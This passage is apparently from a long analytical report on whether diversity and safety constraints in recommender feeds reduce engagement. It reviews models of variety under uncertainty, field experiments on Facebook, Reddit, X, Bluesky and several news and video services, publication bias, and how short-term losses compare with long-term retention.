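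Peng and colleagues also tested data from 206 users of GoodReads, a book site. They took ten books from each user's history and built two lists, one of the books closest to all ten on average and one of the books closest to each of the ten in turn. They then compared both lists with another book from the same history. The second list, which was more varied, was a worse match on average, but its best book was a closer match than the first list's best. No reader chose from either list, so this shows only that the result doesn't depend on neat genres.

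The argument depends on uncertainty about what the user wants. If it were certain that they wanted a comedy tonight, two comedies would please them 96% of the time and one of each only 80%. Better prediction can still increase variety across users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better matching moved viewing away from the most popular titles and raised engagement, though each person could still have seen a narrower list.

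### Variety as insurance

A recommender may also have the wrong probabilities. Suppose the film viewer really wants a comedy 40% of the time, not 70%. Two comedies then have a 38% chance of producing a hit, while one film of each kind still has an 80% chance, however often the viewer wants a comedy. Even accuracy would favour the mixed list, with 0.80 expected hits against 0.64. The company would have predicted that switching to the mixed list would cut expected hits by 29%, when it would actually raise them by 25%.

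*Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) treats variety as protection for the people a ranking serves worst. Its example is a search for "jaguar", which could mean the car or the animal. For each possible meaning, the paper measures how much worse the list is than one made only for that meaning. It then averages this loss over the worst-served fraction of users, as banks do when measuring the risk of rare large losses.

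In the film example, two comedies are useless to someone who wants a documentary, and average relevance for that person falls by 0.8. With one film of each genre, the loss is 0.4 whichever genre the user wants. A company concerned with the worst-served 30% of users would therefore choose one of each. A company that averaged over all users would choose two comedies, because the average loss is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for one of each. The choice switches when β, the share of worst-served users considered, is 60%. This argument holds even if people use more than one item, but it assumes that a very bad list matters more than its share of the average.

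Takehi and colleagues tested a re-ranking algorithm on two sets of search queries and on film ratings from 42,902 people. With β at 5%, it reduced the worst-case loss by about 20–30% and average relevance by about 3–5%. The best result came with lists of 25 items, where the worst-case loss fell by 33% and average relevance by 2%. With β at 80%, average relevance barely fell, but the worst-case loss fell by only 2–3%.

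Several standard methods of diversifying a list were mostly no better for the worst-served users than no diversification. Many of these methods score the list separately for each possible meaning of the query, then average the scores, weighted by how common each meaning is. If the score is a simple sum over items, this average equals the ordinary relevance score, so the method ranks items by relevance alone. A company that used such a method could find that diversity did not reduce user satisfaction, but only because its lists had hardly changed.

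Takehi and colleagues then added random errors to the estimated probabilities. With the largest errors, their algorithm had the best average relevance on all three datasets, so its safeguard raised average relevance instead of lowering it. But those errors had a standard deviation of about 0.7 on probabilities between 0 and 1, which makes the estimates close to useless. With ordinary errors, a small loss of average relevance is more likely.

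Whether that loss matters depends on how people judge a service. Takehi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people remember failed searches more than successful ones. If so, average relevance understates the benefit of avoiding failures, but if people weigh good and bad sessions equally, the 3–5% is a real loss. Their experiments used relevance labels and past ratings instead of live users, so they can't settle this.

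### Endless feeds and single answers

The case for variety weakens as people use more of what they are shown. Peng and colleagues simulated the 70/30 user with a list of ten films and a 50% chance that the user would like a film of the kind they wanted. The best list has six comedies if the user will watch one or two films, and ten if they will watch five or more. But with a hundred films to choose from, about half should be comedies even for someone who will watch ten.

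*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video apps, where a typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The user at least briefly considers all 400, because each video fills the screen and starts by itself. They can watch a second good comedy after the first, and a documentary they don't want interrupts them. The number of videos they like is therefore a fairly good measure of how well such a feed serves them. The app also sends only 10 to 20 videos at a time, so after a few skips it can detect that the user wants comedy tonight and stop including other genres just in case.

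Variety could still help on these feeds if people get tired of similar videos. The 2023 version of the paper notes that falling attention also makes each further item of a type worth less. Some live results fit this explanation. In *ConAlign* (2026), a test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, variety and retention both rose without a loss of watch time. Pinterest found that removing its diversity step raised saves on the first day but lowered them by the second week. *NEXT* (2026), which added a model that suggests logical follow-ups to a video, raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51% on a platform with about 100 million users. Its suggestions would have scored badly on replayed logs. But *NEXT* improved the recommender instead of constraining it, so its gain doesn't show what a diversity rule would do.

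For an assistant that gives a single answer, the expected number of hits equals the chance of at least one hit, so the argument can't show that a refusal reduces user satisfaction less than it appears to. It applies better to an assistant asked for ten film suggestions, although an assistant can also ask what the person is in the mood for. For safety rules on feeds, the copying experiment described earlier provides more direct evidence of mismeasurement, because a hateful post made people more curious but entertained them less.

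### Variety for the user and variety for society

Peng and colleagues' model justifies showing people things they might want. Many diversity rules, especially for news, have a different purpose. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, set out four views of what a news recommender should do in a democracy:

- On the liberal view, it should follow each reader's interests, even if they choose mainly cat videos and celebrity news.
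- On the participatory view, everyone should see the same important topics, though not necessarily the same articles.
- The deliberative view calls for a range of opinions on whatever the public is debating.
- The critical view gives priority to marginalised voices.

The model supports the liberal view, but supports the others only where readers happen to want what those views prescribe. Civic aims don't always call for more topics. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) notes that a recommender could aim to create expert citizens by giving people a lot of information on a few topics.

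People who build recommenders often want diversity for more than one reason. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed twelve staff at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. All but one mentioned balancing topics or categories, to keep users engaged and avoid too much of the same thing. Staff at the broadcaster also wanted to show people views unlike their own. At the library, some were happy for people to read only comics and manga, while others wanted to steer them towards more highbrow books. Staff who all favour diversity can therefore disagree about whether a reader's dissatisfaction counts against it.

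Suppose a civic rule requires the list in the film example to include a political debate that the user never wants to watch. In a list of two, replacing the documentary with the debate reduces the chance of a hit from 80% to 56%. In a list of ten, replacing one of five documentaries reduces it from 99.97% to 99.93%. The loss is tiny because the user can ignore the debate, but if they do, the rule achieves very little. A rule that gets people to watch the debate takes time from things they would have preferred, unless they turn out to like it.

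Some users like diverse recommendations, or at least don't mind them. Mulder, Inel and colleagues studied more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, and found that they were willing to read recommendations with diverse viewpoints, and that presentation affected how they read them. *One Recommender Fits All?* contrasts society's interest in the most diverse recommendations possible with users' preference for welcome surprises. Larger increases in diversity may be harder to justify. *It Ain't Easy*, an experiment with 715 people, varied how many alternative voices appeared in the news they read. This had very small effects at best on tolerance, support for policies and political participation, and extreme versions may have made readers less satisfied. A single session can't rule out larger benefits from years of varied news, but *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative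 Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) also describes the evidence for democratic benefits as limited.

One compromise is to let users decide how varied their recommendations are. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a live trial of a recommender that people could adjust. The standard ranking had a click rate of 65.37% and a more varied one 62.07%, a relative loss of 5%. The paper concludes that variety works best as an option that users control. The lower click rate is weak support for this, since people can click on a smaller share of a list and still be more likely to find something they want. But an option does protect users from variety they dislike. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of research, also suggests such controls, because people may disengage if varied content doesn't match their interests. The drawback, if the variety is meant to serve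 a civic purpose, is that people who see only one side of a debate could leave the option off.

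## Are deployed feeds already at their optimum?

How much a constraint lowers engagement depends partly on how good the feed was before. The view that constraints lower engagement a lot assumes that companies' feeds are on or near the Pareto frontier. If a feed is well below the frontier, a better ranking could raise both variety and engagement.

The best possible total for the earlier ten-slot feed is 50 minutes of viewing, or 48 with two slots reserved for a second topic. If a company's actual feed gets only 46 minutes, reserving the two slots and filling all ten as well as possible would raise viewing time by 2 minutes. The formula still gives a 4% loss, because the company could have reached 50 minutes without the rule. Much of the disagreement arises because some people compare the constrained feed with the best possible one and others compare it with the existing one.

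Live tests compare a feed that has an added safety or diversity constraint with the existing feed. If engagement rises, the existing feed was not at its optimum for engagement. A fall is harder to interpret, because a badly designed constraint can reduce engagement whether or not the existing feed was at its optimum.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The broadest independent test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month browser-extension experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray and colleagues compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

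- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that break political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
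- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five, an index of affective polarization (how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap, which averaged 40 points, narrowed by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so the change reverses roughly two and a half years of growth.

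The table gives the effects of each ranker. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest in minutes per day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
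| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

In the pooled results, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% of average use) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). Two of the three platforms therefore lost some engagement, although the paper's full title says polarization can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". Across all three combined, time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%. There may have been no overall loss, but a small one is more likely.

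These pooled figures for time may not cover all five rankers. They almost exactly match the figures for the two bridging rankers alone, as do the pooled figures for likes, shares and other actions. The statistical model could explain this, because it compares people on the same calendar day who are also the same number of days from their start date. Most of the control group had earlier start dates than the other three rankers, so those three would have little effect on the pooled figures. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a much smaller rise on X (0.13 minutes) and falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

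### Was X below the frontier?

Stray and colleagues conclude from the X result that nobody can assume every platform is on the frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of the findings, says the team doesn't know why X differed from the other two platforms.

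There is fairly good evidence that X's feed is not already at its optimum. Four of the five estimates are positive, and the ranker that also demoted toxic posts raised time on X by 16%. But the gain came from people who already used X for more than five minutes a week. When Stray and colleagues left those people out, X use barely changed, and the fall in combined time more than doubled and became statistically clear. The extension also recorded only desktop use, so some of the extra minutes could have replaced time on phones. And X may not be trying to maximise minutes.

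In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms "despite the headline pushed by the paper". Stafford guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a respite and stayed longer, while Facebook and Reddit hadn't gone that far. This explanation fits the bridging rankers, but it doesn't fit Diverse Approval well, since that ranker replaced X's political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties, yet time on X fell by 17%. Diverse Approval drew its posts from a single pool for all users, with no personalisation, so many people may have found them dull, which could explain the fall.

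In the X experiment described earlier, filtering partisan attacks slightly reduced the time people spent on the platform. Piccardi and colleagues report in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) that participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, and that the gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by about 2 points. So whether X can reduce hostility without reducing time spent seems to depend on the details of the ranking.

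### Worse experiences, more clicks

Participants reported a slightly worse experience. The experience index described earlier fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. It fell more among Democrats, who made up 62% of the sample, than among everyone else.

The fall in reported experience is the firmer of the two survey findings. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, so there is a fair chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The fall in experience would remain significant after a standard correction for this, but the fall in polarization would not.

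Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news lowers people's mood, that posts contradicting their beliefs are unpleasant, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may displace ones they value. Unfamiliar accounts can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also brought in posts from accounts people didn't follow and left reported experience almost unchanged. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also reports that the team had no real cycle of testing the rankers on users first. A company that refined its rankers over several rounds could probably avoid some of the damage.

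Engagement was a poor guide to how people rated their experience. With Challenging Stereotypes, participants liked, shared and otherwise acted on posts about 11% more, but reported a worse experience. With Diverse Approval, they did so 9% less and reported no clear change. A company choosing between these two rankers by engagement would have picked the one with the worse reported experience. The index used to measure experience isn't a pure measure of satisfaction, since half of its questions are about whether people saw something that affected them negatively or was bad for the world. Someone who reads more news will see more of both, but might still be glad to have read it.

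Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic comes closest to what the title describes. It reduced polarization, with no clear change in reported experience or in total time across the three platforms. However, the experiment was too small to show that it is better than the other four.

### Near-duplicates on a Dutch news site

Companies' tests of their own products avoid some of these problems because they cover phones and draw on the full catalogue. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports one such test from NU.nl, a large Dutch news site whose editors worried that personalisation would narrow what readers saw. For two weeks in January 2025, the site randomly split its users into four equal groups.

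One group got the ordinary personalised lists. A second got interleaved lists, which take the best article from each of six topics in turn. For the other two groups, the system started with twice as many articles as it needed and repeatedly dropped the one most similar to the rest. It measured similarity by the articles' words for one group, and for the other it used BERT, a language model that represents their meaning.

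| Method | Average similarity within a list | Usual number of topics in the top five | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Interleaving | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Removing similar articles (words) | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |
| Removing similar articles (BERT) | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |

The BERT version raised clicks by 2.6% relative to the ordinary list, while interleaving lowered them by about 7%. The difference probably comes from the items each method used as replacements. For a list of five, the BERT version drew only from the reader's ten best matches. Interleaving had to include every topic, and Verachtert and colleagues say that the fourth to sixth topics were often irrelevant to the reader. A test on the same site could therefore have shown that variety raises or lowers engagement, depending on the method tested.

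The ordinary list was evidently below the frontier. Its recommender matched each article to the reader separately, so several similar football stories could fill one list. Dropping some of them made room for something else the reader might want, as in Peng and colleagues' model.

In March 2025, NU.nl also surveyed readers of its fully personalised page, running the BERT version one week and the ordinary list the next. Readers rated the BERT list more relevant (3.69 against 3.38 out of 5) but not more varied (3.48 against 3.67, a difference that could be due to chance). This is weak evidence, because only about 180 people answered each week, or 1.5% of those asked, and the news differed between the weeks. If the results hold up, they are encouraging for the site's click rate, but less so for editors who want readers to notice a wider range of topics.

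### One technique, opposite results

Pinterest and pass Culture, a French government app, have both tested a technique called a determinantal point process. It picks a set of items S with probability

$$P(S) \propto \Big(\prod_{i \in S} q_i\Big)^2 \times \text{Vol}(S)^2$$

where q_i is the predicted relevance of item i. Each item is also a list of numbers describing its content, which can be drawn as an arrow, and Vol(S) is the volume that the arrows span. Similar items point in nearly the same direction and span very little. For two items, Vol² is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99 and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.19. If all the items are equally relevant, the system picks the dissimilar pair about five times as often. The similar pair would need relevance scores about 50% higher to have the same chance.

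When Pinterest removed the component that adds variety to its home feed, a measure of time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week. The variety was therefore helping engagement, at least over that period.

Adding determinantal point processes, a technique for diversifying recommendations, sharply reduced engagement on pass Culture, an app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on culture. Most of their bookings are for books and cinema, and the technique was meant to broaden that range. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on about 400,000 users for ten days. The diversity score gave points for recommendations in categories, venues or genres that were new to the user.

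| Version | Click rate | Change in clicks | Change in diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.54% | – | – |
| Diversified, with relevance scores | 0.34% | −37% | +12% |
| Diversified, ignoring relevance | 0.29% | −46% | +15% |

These are among the largest losses in any published production test, and they seem to come more from the system's design than from its goal. The system sampled 60 items from the user's top 1,000, and relevance had little influence on the choice. In an offline check, average relevance fell by 24% with the relevance scores and 27% without them, which suggests the scores were too close together to outweigh the volume term. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give relevance more weight, which would let them trace the Pareto frontier instead of testing a point that is probably well below it.

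The test also did not establish that the app broadened anyone's habits, because the diversity score measures what the app recommended, not what people booked. Even if the average click became 12% more novel, a 37% drop in clicks would leave total novelty (the number of clicks times their average novelty) about 29% lower.

### Small gains on very large platforms

On commercial platforms, the published effects of diversified ranking are usually around 1% or less. For example, in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested three methods on a short-video platform with more than 100 million daily users. They ran each method at two stages of the system, from the first rough selection of videos to the final ordering, for 3 to 13 days.

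The first method, exploration, gives some space to categories the user rarely sees. The second divides a video's predicted score by the average for its category, so a video ranks highly because this user is unusually likely to watch it, not because everyone likes that category. The third rewards variety within each run of ten videos.

| Method | Stage | Categories seen | Likes | Comments | Time per user |
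|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | First selection | +1.27% | −0.15% | 0.00% | −0.03% |
| Exploration | Fine ranking | +0.77% | −0.01% | +0.17% | −0.02% |
| Category adjustment | Coarse ranking | +2.76% | −1.07% | −1.30% | +0.10% |
| Category adjustment | Fine ranking | +3.36% | +0.42% | −0.43% | +0.14% |
| Variety within runs | Fine ranking | −0.18% | +0.73% | −0.82% | +0.02% |
| Variety within runs | Final re-ranking | −0.06% | +0.42% | −0.26% | +0.08% |

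All six versions made consecutive videos 0.9% to 4.6% less repetitive. Li, Pan and colleagues describe the results as an improvement. Time spent did rise in four of the six versions, but comments fell in most of them. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and given the variation in time spent assumed earlier, a change of 0.14% would be hard to detect even with ten million users per group. The safest reading is that more variety made almost no difference to time spent.

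In the platform's records, watch time also varied with the number of categories in runs of ten videos with similar predicted relevance, and the most varied runs were sometimes watched for less time. A company might therefore gain from adding a little more variety but lose from adding a lot more.

*DEGR* (2026) reports that a new system for ordering items on the homepage of JD, a Chinese online retailer, raised the click rate by 1.22% over seven days. Without its "exploration diversity constraint", the same system raised it by 0.72%. The constraint added half a percentage point, so the unconstrained version can't have found the best lists. But judging by its name, this constraint seems to guide the system's search for good lists rather than guarantee every user a minimum amount of variety.

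Better tuning can also raise variety and engagement together. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) used language-model agents to search for better settings on a production recommender that engineers had already tuned. At the final stage, the new settings raised diversity by 3.43% and also raised both engagement measures the team tracked. In *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026), a new way of finding candidate videos raised likes, shares and similar actions by 0.08% and the diversity of what people engaged with by 0.30%. Both tests suggest that mature systems are not yet at their optimum. But neither company imposed a diversity requirement, so adding one to the improved system could still reduce engagement.

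### A simpler model at a German broadcaster

Sometimes a feed is below the frontier because its operator has chosen the wrong model. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared three recommenders on the video service of ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. A neural network did best when tested on replayed logs. In a two-week live test with 109,318 users, it was beaten by an older, simpler method that recommends programmes similar to those a person has already watched.

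| Recommender | Click rate | Share of each programme watched | Share of catalogue recommended | Recommendations from the most popular 2% | Variety within a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| Matrix factorization | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 0.62 |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% | 0.60 |
| Editors' fixed list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% | 0.64 |

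The differences in click rate among the three personalised models could be due to chance, but the simple method's lead in the share watched is clear. The simple method also recommended more of the catalogue and favoured the most popular programmes less, both of which ARD counts as public value. If ARD had relied on the replayed logs to choose a model, it would have picked one that was worse on all of these measures, and might then have blamed its public mission for low engagement.

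However, the simple method had the least varied lists, so the test doesn't show that a list can be made more varied without losing clicks. The editors' list was more varied than any of the personalised ones and got less than a third of the simple method's clicks. Most of that gap is probably due to the lack of personalisation, since everyone in the group got items from the same list, which the editors didn't update during the test.

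### The launches that companies don't publish

Companies rarely publish failed launches, so the published record probably makes diversity look better than it is. *AgenticRecTune* says that short-term drops in engagement "frequently plague aggressive diversity adjustments", but published papers on diversified ranking mostly describe gains. If such drops are frequent, most of them must go unreported.

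Microsoft's experiments give a rough idea of how many failures might be missing from published results. Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments* quotes Ron Kohavi, who worked on them, as saying that about a third of changes designed to improve a key measure did so, another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse. If diversity changes had the same record and companies published only the successes, every published result would show engagement rising. Diversity rules probably raise engagement less often than Microsoft's changes improved their target measures, since raising engagement usually isn't their main purpose.

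Academic research has a similar bias. Neil Malhotra, a political economist, measured it using a programme that lists every experiment it runs. In a summary on the statmodeling blog, he reports that experiments with null results were 40 percentage points less likely to be published. No public list of company tests exists, so nobody can do the same calculation for recommenders.

Selective publication also exaggerates the published gains. Suppose a change really raises clicks by 0.05%, and the test has a standard error of 0.1%. The estimate has to exceed 0.196% to count as a significant gain. That happens in about 7% of tests, and the average estimate in those tests is 0.24%, nearly five times the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) describes eight large tests of common website changes, such as rounded buttons, and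 warns that many widely shared claims of large gains rest on small experiments. Even with a median of 2.4 million users, its tests couldn't reliably detect realistic changes in revenue per user.

The results least exposed to this bias are less favourable to variety. Stray and colleagues had registered their outcomes in advance, so they had good reason to report the lost time and the worse experiences. Pass Culture is a public programme, and its team published a 46% loss. These two cases are a reason to treat a run of small published gains with caution, although they can't establish a pattern, and a large platform's engineers may be better at designing diversity rules.

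Publication bias matters less for the narrower question of whether any deployed feeds are below the frontier, because one sound positive result is enough to show that some are. NU.nl's test probably qualifies, since the improvement has an obvious cause and the paper also reports the method that failed. The published tests can't show how common such feeds are. The room for improvement also shrinks as companies make these changes, because once a site has removed the near-duplicates from its lists, any further variety has to displace articles that readers were more likely to want.

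## Does lost engagement last, and is it lost satisfaction?

Most of the company tests described so far ran for about two weeks or less. They overstate the long-term loss from a constraint if the early loss fades, and understate it if the loss grows. Even a permanent loss of engagement may hurt the company without hurting its users, because the lost time may be time they didn't enjoy.

### How a short test can reject a good change

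Suppose a video app loses 3% of its users every month. A rule against misleading titles would lower the time each remaining user spends by 0.5%, but it would also reduce the monthly loss of users to 2.9%, because fewer people get fed up and leave. Leaving out new users, the totals would develop like this:

| Months after launch | Users left per 1,000, old feed | Users left per 1,000, with the rule | Change in total time spent |
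|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 971 | −0.4% |
| 3 | 913 | 915 | −0.2% |
| 6 | 833 | 838 | +0.1% |
| 12 | 694 | 702 | +0.7% |
| 24 | 481 | 493 | +2.0% |

The rule's benefit starts to outweigh its loss after about five months. A two-week test would show a loss of about 0.4% and almost none of the benefit, since by then the rule would have kept only one extra user in 2,000. The company also couldn't tell users who had quit from those on holiday that soon.

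Looking only at the long-run effect can also mislead. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, describe changes that look good at first and neutral later, but lower total value because some users have left in the meantime. Their method uses groups of users from a single short test to estimate both the long-run effect and the change in the value of users' remaining time with the product. A company could then avoid waiting two years for results, provided that early behaviour predicts later behaviour well.

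Losses can also grow over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, reports that in Google's experiments with the number of ads it shows, the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off along an exponential curve. On such a curve, if half of the final effect appears in the first month, a two-week test captures less than 30% of it. The losses from chronological feeds, which persisted for months or years, may follow a similar pattern.

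### How often effects reverse

Short-term effects rarely seem to reverse completely. *Evaluating for the long term* cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other. Effects more often change in size. A badge that Pinterest tested raised daily active users by 7% soon after it appeared, but by 2.5% in the long run.

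The sign of a two-week result may be less reliable for constraints than these figures suggest. The same source lists changes to content quality or relevance signals among the few cases where reversals are more common. Rules against clickbait or spam are changes of this kind. Two months may also be too short to show a reversal, since the rule in the example above would still look like a loss at that point.

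Long tests are also probably skewed toward changes that looked promising from the start. A company that rejects a quality rule after two weeks has no reason to keep testing it, so nobody finds out whether the loss would have faded.

### YouTube's tabloid videos and Facebook's missing rules

The best-known reversals are from YouTube and Facebook. In 2012, YouTube moved towards optimising for watch time, and clicks fell but retention later rose. This changed the primary objective rather than adding a constraint, and clicks would be expected to fall when a company stops maximising them. Cunningham and colleagues, who report the case, give no size for either effect and mention no comparison group, so retention might have risen without the change.

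YouTube did something closer to a constraint when it lowered the ranking scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a holdout group.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment, applying fewer quality rules to a random group of users than to everyone else. After a month, these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than other users. Turning off the rules against clickbait and "ad farms" (pages that exist mainly to show ads) had the largest effect.

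Other changes over the same period could also explain these results. Comparison groups rule out much of this, since both groups of Facebook users went through the same elections, redesigns and new competitors. But if the group with fewer rules was also exempt from any that Facebook introduced during those two years, the later fall reflects more rules than the early rise does. At YouTube, the recommender may have needed several weeks of data to learn what fans of tabloid-style videos would watch instead. The loss would still have been temporary, but the recovery would be due to better substitutes, not to people coming to prefer a cleaner feed.

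Companies are also more likely to remember and repeat stories in which the responsible choice turned out well. The figures for the tabloid videos come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Facebook's results are less open to this objection, because the one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. But leakers and journalists also choose what to publish. Neither company's result has a margin of error, and there seems to be no public record of demotions after which engagement never recovered.

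A company that can't wait years can look at which kind of engagement fell. Staff at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that long, effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to matter more for retention. A constraint that reduces clicks but not bookmarks or follows is therefore probably less harmful to retention than one that reduces all three. This is only a rule of thumb, because keen users both bookmark more and return more, which makes it hard for platforms to tell whether bookmarking itself makes people return.

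### Engagement that users don't want

Constraints remove some content that users engage with but say they don't want. Milli and colleagues also tested a timeline ranked by users' stated preferences. Twitter's engagement ranking showed more emotional, partisan and hostile tweets than this timeline did. Removing some of these tweets would bring the feed closer to what users say they want, even if they clicked less.

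According to a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post, among other signals, to predict which posts a user would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. So a change that makes a feed less inflammatory can also make people rate its posts more highly.

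Satisfaction with the whole product moves much less than ratings of single posts. One of Facebook's largest ranking changes, the switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions", increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5% in a 2018 holdout test. Later measurements of satisfaction with the feed found effects that were barely significant or not significant. Such measures are "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions, according to one internal document.

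### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, avoided one problem with testing from outside, which is that researchers usually don't know how the platform's own ranking works. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so they built three:

- an engagement feed, similar to those on X and Facebook;
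- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which moved down toxic posts and accounts that post unusually often, and moved up constructive posts.

In a study led by William Brady, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of these feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The diversified feed can be treated as a soft safety constraint because the paper's supplement describes a penalty for toxic posts, although Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself".

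Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* compares engagement, chronological and diversified feeds on Bluesky. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common on the engagement feed than on the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. The diversified feed had less toxic content and outrage than the engagement feed throughout. After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Brady concludes that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users happy "may be overstated".

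The result on enjoyment is encouraging but tentative. The researchers measured enjoyment by asking how far people agreed with four statements, such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky," and the supplement lists this as an exploratory outcome. With two measures of enjoyment, two periods and three pairs of feeds, there were up to twelve comparisons, any of which could have shown a difference by chance. People with more extreme political views were also somewhat more likely to stay in the study with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed, which could explain part of the difference in enjoyment.

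The experiment provides little evidence about lost engagement because Brady and colleagues told participants to keep their assigned feed as the default, log in twice a day, and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. They found no clear difference in weekly logins, which is unsurprising given those instructions. After the election, users of the diversified feed logged in an estimated 0.5 fewer times per week than users of the engagement feed, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 fewer to 2.1 more. A loss of 3.2 logins would be nearly a quarter of the 14 required each week. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the diversified feed didn't lose people to boredom, but this experiment couldn't have ruled out such a loss.

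The researchers also filtered spam, hate speech and sexual content out of the posts before ranking them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how removing hate speech affects enjoyment. Bluesky is a small, left-leaning network that was growing extremely fast in those weeks as people left X, so its users may have been unusually keen to escape hostile politics.

According to the supplement, at their peak, 15.8% of the posts from outside a user's network were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from within it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts did more harm to people whose feeds had more posts from peers. A company that moved down only strangers' toxic posts might therefore remove much of the toxicity without making people feel cut off, though neither experiment tested this.

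### Asking whether people would come back for more

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, but there was no clear public evidence at the time. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, have since published evidence from a large social media platform in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for "more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped, so the answers weren't limited to videos people had already shown they liked.

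A model using each person's past and current activity predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would come back the next day. Adding their answer to a question about returning raised the accuracy to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" or to a question about how well the video matched their interests made no significant difference.

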